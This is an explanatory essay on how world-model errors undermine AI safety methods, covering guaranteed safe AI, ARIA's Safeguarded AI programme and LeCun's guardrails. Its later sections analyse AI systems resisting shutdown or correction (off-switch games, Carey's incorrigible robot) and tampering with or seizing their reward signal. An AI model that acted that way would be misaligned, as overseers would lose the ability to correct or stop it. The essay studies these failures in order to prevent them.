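All the planners overestimated the discounted return they would receive, on average by 2.05 to 2.19 when they looked 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. These errors are large, since the main planner typically earned between 1 and 2.5 per episode on the easier task. But the main planner overestimated by almost the same amount as the random-search planners, and Younger found no evidence that it exploited the model more than they did.

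He attributes the optimism to the network that estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. He had trained it to predict better-than-average outcomes in the data, so its estimates would have been too high even for plans that nobody had optimised. The experiment doesn't measure how much selection added, because every planner it compared chose plans by predicted return. It does count against the idea that a stronger or more direct optimiser always does more damage, though it used only one trained model for each setting and a robot with only two controls.

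### Checks inside the same model

Engineers often check whether a plan is safe by simulating it in a world model. If the planner used the same model to find the plan, it has already searched for plans that pass this check. That search partly selects for model errors that make a plan look safe.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose from 100 routes, of which 10 are slow and safe, and 90 are faster but exceed the 2% limit on falls. The model has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each dangerous route, independently of the others. If a person who had never used the model proposed one dangerous route, the check would catch it 95% of the time. But the planner picks the fastest route that passes, so it picks a dangerous one whenever at least one of the 90 passes, which happens 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). Running the check again on the chosen route adds no evidence, because the result will be the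 same.

Younger's results show that such a check can still be useful. His model predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, and every planner had to keep the predicted distance above a margin. With margins of at least 10 centimetres, about 1 in 2,000 plans that passed the check were followed by a contact within the planning horizon, compared with about 1 in 30 plans that failed it. Most contacts happened when the planner found no plan that passed and the robot moved anyway.

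Without a margin, the main planner on the easier task found, at 97% of steps, a plan that passed the check and that it could not improve by small changes. Yet 57% of episodes ended in a contact. A fast plan tends to pass as close to a hazard as the check allows, so even a small error in the predicted distance can cause a collision. A margin of half a metre cut the share of episodes ending in a contact to 7%, but also reduced the return somewhat. On the more crowded task, the same margin made things worse because the planner often had no plan that passed.

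Checking the route with a second model gives new evidence if that model makes different mistakes. Suppose the second model also wrongly passes 5% of dangerous routes, independently of the first. If the owner uses it only once, to check the route the planner has chosen, a dangerous route gets through about 5% of the time. If the planner can keep proposing routes until one passes both checks, the figure rises to 20%, because the planner is now selecting for routes that both models get wrong.

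Two models trained on the same data may not make independent errors. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers on the same comparisons and used the disagreement between the scorers to estimate their errors on the planner's proposals. The true spread of the errors was up to 2.8 times as large as this estimate, because the scorers had learned many of the same mistakes.

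## What does a safety proof relative to a model establish about the world?

A safety proof shows that a system meets its specification in every situation that the world model allows. A simulation can't show this, because it tries only some of those situations. But a proof that uses the planner's own model will repeat that model's mistakes, as would any other check that relies on the model.

Some researchers want to rely on proofs of this kind to make advanced AI safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version guaranteed safe AI. Critics have raised detailed objections to it, and a £59 million UK government programme has tried to put it into practice.

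### Model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

For the delivery robot, the model would describe the building and the chance of a fall at each step, the specification would be the 2% limit, and the verifier could be a program like PRISM. The route could come from a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks the route, not the network, and the robot follows only routes that pass.

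Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results are also reliable only if future conditions resemble past ones. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without a failure, but if other drivers then become more aggressive, that record no longer shows how safe the car is. The researchers compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for using models, though engineers trust that theory because it has correctly predicted how real bridges behave.

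An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it meets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

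The verifier proves only that the guarantee holds relative to the model. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a choice for society, or whether the model covers every relevant effect, which is a question about the world. If a robot's model leaves out a stairwell, the verifier can't detect the omission, because it checks only against the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers, from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10, and consider Level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. At Level 8, the verifier searches for failures and can calculate how much of the space of possible cases it has not covered. At Level 9, it gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure in the model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. These levels measure how firmly a conclusion follows from the model. The calculation that gave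 the delivery robot a 1.0% risk of a fall would qualify for Level 9, but the true risk was 9.6%.

### Six levels of world model

A separate scale ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if someone built them successfully. The last column of the table applies each level to the delivery robot.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A robot that has learned from past trips which routes to take |
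| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see |
| 2 | A learned model that generates possible causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models written by humans | Many accounts of why robots slip, weighted by the evidence |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | An account of slipping that flooring engineers have checked line by line |
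| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | A friction model derived from the mechanics of the wheels and floor |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second, whatever the sensors report |

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the approaches on this scale into those that count as guaranteed safe AI, those that may count or come close, and those that fail to provide strong quantitative guarantees. An approach's level doesn't always determine its category, because some approaches leave important details open. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. A world model that a language model writes as a program could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

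Level 5 uses no world model, so it has no model error, but few claims about outcomes can hold in every possible world. For example, software can limit the speed it commands in any world, but it can't keep the robot upright in all of them.

Even at Level 4, a model of physics alone isn't enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a perfect model of physical dynamics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells. The specification must also keep the system within the conditions where current physics is known to be accurate. A system can combine levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A claim about accidents involving those people then depends on the weaker model.

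Learned models are also often confidently wrong in new situations. In theory, Bayesian inference solves this by keeping many possible models and weighting each by how well it explains the data. Suppose the delivery robot starts with equal confidence in two models, one with a 0.001 chance of a fall per step beside the stairwell and one with a 0.01 chance. After 100 steps without a fall, the first model has a probability of 71% and the second 29%, so the predicted risk on the short route is 0.71 × 1.0% + 0.29 × 9.6%, or about 3.5%. The planner would reject the route, whereas simple counting from the same data would put the risk at zero.

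Exact Bayesian inference usually requires too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks or sampling methods can approximate it. At least one candidate model must also include the conditions that matter, such as wet floors, because reweighting the models cannot add a condition that both leave out.

### Sound overapproximation

A world model can be inexact and still support a valid proof, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the true environment can do, and perhaps more. If every behaviour the model allows is safe, then so is every behaviour of the true environment.

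Suppose a model's only assumption about the temperature of the robot's battery is that it stays below 50°C. Staying at 20°C and swinging between 10°C and 49°C are both consistent with the model. If the specification requires the battery to stay below 60°C, the proof takes one line, and it is valid for the real battery as long as that battery never reaches 50°C. If the specification requires a temperature below 45°C, no proof is possible from this model, even if the real battery never gets warmer than 35°C.

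The same approach works for probabilities. An engineer who doesn't know the chance of a fall beside the stairwell can assume an upper limit and calculate the worst case for the ten steps of the short route:

| Assumed upper limit per step | Highest possible risk on the short route | Does the model cover the true chance of 0.01? | Can the verifier prove the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | no | yes |
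| 0.01 | 9.6% | yes | no |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | yes | no |

The verifier is right to reject the short route, which is dangerous, but caution can also rule out safe actions. Suppose the engineer worries about hazards missing from the floor plan and allows for up to a 0.001 chance of a fall at every step in the building. The long route takes 30 steps, so its worst-case risk is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3.0%. The verifier must now reject that route too, even if it contains no hazards, and the only plan that provably meets the limit is to stay in the charging dock.

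An engineer who wants to be certain of soundness keeps adding possibilities to the model, and each addition can only make proofs harder. The solution is to learn more about the world. If someone walks the long route and confirms that it has no drops, the engineer can lower the limit there and the proof succeeds, although it then depends on that inspection.

### People as an unconstrained choice

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic in the computer science sense. The model lists the actions each person might take, without saying how likely they are, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one of them.

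Suppose a specification forbids the robot to touch anyone while it is moving, and the model assumes only that people move at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction. On the floor where the robot slid 57 centimetres, it needs 0.76 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, and in that time a person could come about 1.5 metres closer. A controller that brakes whenever someone is within about 2.1 metres therefore meets the specification, ignoring any delay before the brakes engage.

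This proof covers people who step aside and people who walk straight at the robot. Unlike probabilities estimated during the trial period, it would still hold if people changed their behaviour as they got used to the robot.

But someone might run at 6 metres per second, which the model rules out. If the engineer raises the limit to 6, the model covers runners too, but the robot now has to brake for anyone within about 5.2 metres, so it might hardly move in a busy office.

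### Can a useful model of an open world be sound?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, has argued that it can't give strong guarantees about the physical world because nobody can model that world exactly or measure its starting conditions in enough detail. He doubts, for example, that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesiser, because predicting whether a virus will make people ill would require simulating the whole body at the molecular level.

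Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied that safety doesn't require such precision. To rule out infection, she argued, it is enough to show that no pairing of a protein from the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Because this test is an overapproximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Her reply answers the demand for a simulation of the whole body. But it still rests on the assumption that a virus can't enter by any route that a comparison of pairs would miss, such as one that requires several proteins to act together. That assumption has to be tested in laboratories, because a proof that relies on it can't show that it is true.

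Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, objected more broadly that it is infeasible to build models of open domains that are certainly sound and still tight enough to prove anything useful. He also complained that advocates of the proposal cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but general-purpose AI to argue that it is needed.

Ammann largely accepted the limit on scope. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She sees better prospects where scientific understanding is solid. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 programme document, she lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design among the candidates. She answers the complaint about importance by arguing that many narrow guarantees, especially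 for critical infrastructure, would limit the damage that dangerous AI could do. That is a reasonable case for the research, but it gives no guarantee about a general-purpose AI system itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. In the scenarios that worry them most, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably, and they argue that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

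The theorem by Richens and colleagues that agents competent at a wide range of goals contain a world model gives this argument some support. But an attacker needs to predict only the results of the plan it carries out, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The theorem's guarantee is also weakest for rare events, which include most accidents. An accurate model hidden inside a neural network is also of little use to an auditor. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that there may sometimes be a fundamental trade-off between how accurate a model is and how well people can understand it.

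Human psychology is a particularly hard case, and another critic asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of it. The limit on walking speed worked because people can't move arbitrarily fast, but nobody has established a comparable limit on how people respond to what they read. If the model allows every response to a message, including harmful ones, then no message is provably safe. If the model excludes some responses, someone has to show that those responses are impossible.

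Ammann's approach is to keep the AI system from communicating freely. The system may only propose solutions to formally stated problems, and a verifier has to confirm that each solution is correct and unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information and leaves almost no room for manipulation. This avoids the need to model human psychology, but it rules out most advice, writing and negotiation, which don't consist of formal problems with unique solutions. Ammann would relax the uniqueness rule where necessary and limit how much information the choice of solution can carry. However, the more freely the system can communicate, the more a proof of safety depends on how people will react.

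### Does it help to state the assumptions?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the objection to world models applies to every approach, because any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no method can ensure this.

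Explicit assumptions are useful because other people can check them. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the premises behind their risk calculations, so a regulator can challenge them. Similarly, the building's owner could question the delivery robot's figure of 0.001 for a fall and hire someone to measure it.

The figure of 0.001 was wrong, and it would have been just as wrong inside a neural network. Writing an assumption down makes it easier to find and test, but someone still has to test it. People may even be less likely to check a precise number when it comes with a proof.

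Some of a model's assumptions are not written down in it. For example, an engineer's simulator might leave out a loose mat on the landing. No line in the simulator states that there are no loose mats, so an auditor who checks every line will not find that assumption. The requirement that the model cover every relevant effect is meant to address such omissions, but nobody can confirm that the requirement is met by reading the model alone.

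Every method assumes something, but some assume much less than others. The owner could put a locked gate across the stairwell. The claim that the robot won't fall down the stairs would then depend on the gate staying shut and being strong enough to stop the robot, which a caretaker can check in a minute. It would no longer depend on the friction of the floor, the robot's route or the behaviour of people nearby. The claim still relies on a model of the world, though a very small one, so the example doesn't refute Dalrymple and colleagues, who say that the detail a model needs depends on the specification and the setting. The example suggests that engineers can sometimes gain more by changing the environment so that less of it needs modelling than by improving the model.

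Assumptions also enter through perception. Susmit Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar argued in 2020 that the safety case for an autonomous system must show both that the system's internal model of its surroundings is accurate and that its actions are safe given that model. Engineers can usually handle the second part with a guard, a conventional and well-tested component that blocks unsafe actions. The model's accuracy is then the main thing left to assure.

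For the delivery robot, a guard could block any movement that would bring it within 30 centimetres of the top stair. This rule is simple enough for an engineer to verify completely. But the guard also needs the stair's location, and if that comes from the same camera and neural network the planner uses, an error of half a metre will affect both. The guard will then allow the robot to move over the edge, even though it has applied the verified rule correctly. A guard with its own sensor, such as one that points at the floor and detects a drop, would depend on a different and much simpler measurement.

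### What ARIA has built, changed and dropped

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. According to Ammann, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Showing this was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a model and a specification.

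The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. For the tools, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects that share the task of defining languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, probabilistic specifications and proof certificates. One stated goal is to soundly overapproximate a wide range of application domains. For the applications, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine UK research teams would develop methods for quantitative safety guarantees.

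ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme in late 2025. It had planned to grant £18 million to one organisation to train AI systems to use the programme's tools, but put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had advanced faster than he expected, so he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon appear without the grant. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been successful.

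ARIA next changed its work on applications in the physical world, such as energy networks and clinical trials, letting existing projects finish but cancelling a planned second round of funding. According to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this was because rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. This weakens the case for gatekeepers, since a gatekeeper can't restrain a system that people can use without it. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as technical adviser, also now judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI and is due to end in late 2027.

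A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. Interviews are one way to find out what a model has to include, but ARIA's description of the work gives no measure of how well these models match real supply chains. ARIA says it is still building and testing its open-source toolkit.

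Most of the new funding for applications has gone to cybersecurity, where ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million. It is easier to prove things about software than about a building full of people, because a program is itself a formal object. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, as evidence that such proofs are possible but take a lot of work. Verifying 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years.

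ARIA expects AI to make proofs easier to produce. In one benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. A small proof-checking program can confirm each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, people rely more on the specifications and the assumptions around them being right, and need to examine those with particular care.

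Under the call for proposals, the proofs are also not meant to cover attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with the software supply chain or use physical side channels (clues such as a chip's power consumption). ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Even within that share, a bug in the compiler that translates source code for the machine can turn correct code into a vulnerable program.

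ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that assumptions about hardware and software may not hold in use. It therefore plans to pay an independent team to attack the verified systems. In each eight-week cycle, the developers build and prove for six weeks, the attackers try to break the result for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the findings and the next target. The attackers can see the developers' work throughout. If they break a system whose proof is correct, they have found a place where the model or the specification doesn't match the world.

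## Which arguments about the motives of planning agents assume a correct model?

A verifier can check a plan without knowing why the planner chose it. Many arguments about advanced AI concern whether an agent would have a motive to stop people from switching it off, tamper with its own reward, or respect limits its designers built in. In these arguments, an agent has a motive for an action if it calculates a higher value for plans that include the action. Because these calculations use the agent's world model, an error in the model can change the agent's motives as well as its predictions.

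### Why an uncertain agent would keep its off switch

An agent will usually achieve less of its goal, whatever the goal is, if someone switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that an agent can lose its motive to disable its off switch if it is unsure what people want. In their game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, but only the human knows how good the action is.

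Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 to the human, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average.

The robot may have a different degree of confidence, and the human may make mistakes. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of p, and the human makes the wrong decision at a rate of r, then

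value of acting = 20p − 10

value of waiting = 10(p − r)

When p is 0.5, waiting is worth 5 − 10r. Waiting is better than acting when the probability that the action is bad, 1 − p, is greater than r.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
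| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Both p and r come from the robot's model. Suppose the robot is certain that the action is good, when the true probability is 50%. It gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human. If the human errs 10% of the time, it calculates that waiting would lower its expected payoff by 1, so it bypasses the human. At the true probability, the expected payoff is 0 for acting and 4 for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that has to estimate the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

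The model must also connect the human's decision to the value of the action. Suppose it instead assumes that the human presses the switch 30% of the time, whatever the robot is about to do. With 80% confidence, acting is worth 6 and waiting is worth only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The human's decision then gives the robot no information about the action's value. A world model trained on logs of shutdowns could easily learn such a fixed rate if the logs don't record how good the interrupted actions were.

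In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

A correct model doesn't guarantee that an agent will defer either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied cases in which the AI system knows things that the human doesn't. In one example, an AI system has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI system knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

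| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks first, the human can do no better than to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns 1 on average. If the AI system runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. The best joint policy therefore has the AI system sometimes act without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational and the two share a goal.

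Garber and colleagues prove that the AI system can always defer without loss if the human observes everything relevant that the AI system observes. When each observes something relevant that the other does not, giving the human more information can make the AI system defer less.

### When the mistake is in the agent's model of preferences

Designers want an off switch partly in case they have made a mistake. Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the same mistake can remove the agent's motive to obey the switch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is.

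In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, while the robot gives each value a probability of one half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human recommends.

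The faulty robot starts with correct probabilities for θ and is still uncertain about it, but the uncertainty no longer makes it defer, because the risky option looks better for either value of θ. A loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 that a robot can earn at best. Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot also ranks shutting down below the risky option.

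If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can earn 0.9 on average by recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown if the robot goes for the risky one. Working robots earn 1, and faulty ones earn 0. But if there is a path around the place where the command works, a faulty robot will take it.

Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes working robots shut down too. If the reward only makes up for what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or slightly raises the robot's total reward. Carey recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module, even if its reward function and prior beliefs are wrong.

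*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a different error, in which the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The simulated robots used a human's orders to estimate how much the human valued each feature of an action, then chose the action that scored best on that estimate. If people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than one that always obeyed.

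The delivery robot could make this mistake if its model of the owner's preferences contained only travel time and battery use. Suppose it has three routes that take 20, 30 and 40 steps and use 2%, 3% and 4% of the battery. The owner orders the 30-step route because it avoids a room where people are recording music. If the robot adds up weighted scores for time and battery use, no choice of weights makes the 30-step route the best. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never follows an order if no weights in its model would make the ordered action the best.

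They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations. For each one, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. Under the estimation method they recommend, a robot with the right features should nearly always pass. A robot that often fails should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features without harming the others.

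Carey points out that a robot with an error in its world model can pass the test and still not shut down. Suppose the delivery robot's model has a single action, "stop", for both shutting down and pausing for a moment, and the robot always carries it out as a pause. Whenever the owner orders a shutdown, the robot correctly predicts "stop" and passes the test, but then it pauses and drives on.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

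Reward tampering means getting more reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent that moves around a grid, earning reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and losing reward for pushing rocks there. The scores for diamonds and rocks are stored on squares of the grid, and the agent can switch a score between −1 and +1 by standing on the square that stores it.

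Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a design principle called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts future states with its world model, but it scores them with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function on the way. Suppose the grid contains 3 diamonds and 10 rocks:

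| Plan | Reward the agent would actually receive | Score by today's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Push the diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Switch the score for rocks, then push everything | 13 | −7 |

An agent that maximises the reward it will receive chooses to tamper, while one that uses today's reward function pushes only the diamonds and has no direct motive to visit the square.

For this to work, the model must predict what the reward function scores, which here is the positions of diamonds and rocks. A model like MuZero's, which predicts reward directly, isn't enough. If its training data included games with the switched score, it could correctly predict a reward of 13 for tampering, and the agent would have no predicted rock positions to rescore. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses different symbols for the transition function, the reward function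 in the machine and the reward function its designers intended.

The predictions also have to be about the diamonds themselves. If the reward function takes a camera image as input, a plan to hold a picture of diamonds in front of the camera scores well under the current function. *Causal Machine Learning* calls this input tampering and treats it separately from changes to the reward function.

Finally, the agent needs to predict how its actions affect its own reward function. If the model omits the effect of the special square, the agent may cross that square on the way to a diamond. It has no motive to tamper, but crossing the square changes its current reward function, so it starts to push rocks.

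An agent that does predict such changes may gain a different motive. If the owner corrects the reward function, the agent will later pursue something else, and the results may score badly under the current function. An agent that takes its own later choices into account can therefore have a reason to prevent the correction, even if the current function contains Carey's sign error.

### When the reward signal looks like the goal

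Some arguments that planning agents are dangerous also depend on what the agent's model contains. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. If people send a reward whenever they are satisfied with the world, the agent can hypothesize that the goal is whatever satisfied them, or that the goal is the sending of the reward itself. The second hypothesis gives the agent a motive to take control of the reward signal, and no observation can refute it, because every reward the agent has received was one that someone sent.

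The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers intended.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth the cost.
- An experiment that separates the hypotheses is cheap.
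- An agent with enough possible actions can find some way to intervene in its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The agent can act on the second hypothesis even if it gives that hypothesis a low probability. Suppose the delivery robot completes a delivery every 30 steps, receives a reward of 1 each time and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its future deliveries are worth about 2.9. If it could send itself a reward at every step, and those rewards counted, the total would be 100. Suppose the robot gives this a probability of only 0.1%, and trying takes one step. Trying loses about 0.03, because it delays every delivery by a step. It gains about 97 if the hypothesis is right, or roughly 0.1 on average, so the robot should try.

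If the robot's model gives the idea a probability of zero, the robot never acts on it. An incomplete model can therefore make an agent safer in this respect, but that safety would not carry over to a more capable agent that considers the idea.

Others have questioned whether a trained agent pursues reward at all, an objection that Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists among its topics. Training uses reward to adjust a policy, and the finished policy might pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. Cohen and colleagues' argument would then not apply to that agent as it stands, but this gives no assurance about what the agent does pursue. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* also notes that the assumption about possible actions fails for simple systems with restricted actions.

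In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents to which these assumptions don't apply. The 2022 paper discusses several candidates, such as agents that plan only a short way ahead, imitate people or avoid risk, and raises concerns about them.

Another candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goal from their behaviour, but this can also be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another possible goal, then seeing the person take one of these actions can't make the agent certain of the true goal, even if the person makes no mistakes.

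*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a different argument for danger, that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal. The paper acknowledges that this argument assumes the agent treats its goal as settled, and calls work on agents uncertain about their goals the strongest available reply.

### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, expects planning with a world model to make AI systems safer. In his design, the planner looks for actions that complete a task while satisfying "guardrail objectives", which LeCun (2023) defined in slides for a talk at MIT as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In a later talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that, unlike large language models, are controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises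 his position as "safe by construction" and reports that he compared the risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

LeCun has kept the central idea. In his April lecture *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he described guardrail objectives as implementing safety constraints, and he listed "controllable and safe" among the properties of AMI Labs' systems. On its website, AMI Labs promises plans that are "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun has also made a weaker claim, reported in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, that such systems will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable".

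In the 2026 design, the world model predicts an abstract description ŝ of each future state. The planner then looks for the actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost(ŝₙ) + guardrail cost(ŝ₁) + guardrail cost(ŝ₂) + … + guardrail cost(ŝₙ)

This has an advantage over training a system to imitate safe behaviour, because the planner applies the guardrails to every plan it considers, including plans for new tasks. But every ŝ in the formula is a prediction. Suppose the delivery robot's guardrail adds a penalty of 1,000 to any route with more than a 2% risk of a fall. If the robot's model predicts a 1.0% risk on the short route when the true risk is 9.6%, the guardrail adds no penalty and the robot takes that route, even though nobody has altered or switched off the guardrail.

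The abstract descriptions may also omit hazards. LeCun wants the model to ignore irrelevant or unpredictable details so that it can predict the rest accurately. It might leave out a loose mat on the landing as one such detail, and then no guardrail that takes only the description as input could respond to the mat.

LeCun does expect models to be wrong sometimes. His 2026 slides recommend using reinforcement learning to adjust the world model, or the part that estimates future cost, when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. This can prevent later accidents but not the first one. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed systems that would predict how reliable their own predictions are. LeCun said that if the outcome of an action is uncertain, the system should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He was describing curiosity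 in science, not safety, and a guardrail would have to discourage this kind of experiment beside a stairwell.

Critics also reply that the guardrails are the hard part, because nobody knows how to write a formula that captures harm to people. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that more than half of the main text of LeCun's 2022 proposal is about the world model. A more sympathetic reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, agrees that LeCun's confidence isn't yet justified but argues that a modified version of his architecture might work. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but says the same of rival approaches such as training language models with human feedback.

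"Safe by construction" is therefore a conditional guarantee. It holds if the model predicts every relevant harm, the guardrails penalise those harms enough to outweigh the task objective, and the search finds a plan that avoids them. The comparison with aeroplanes doesn't remove these conditions, because aircraft engineers also test their models against real flights.

### Acting on the worst plausible theory

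One response to model error is to consult many models and act on the most pessimistic one that the data haven't ruled out. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues derive bounds on harm that a separate system could use to reject an agent's actions. The agent's motives then matter less, because the system would reject a dangerous action whatever the agent's reason for proposing it.

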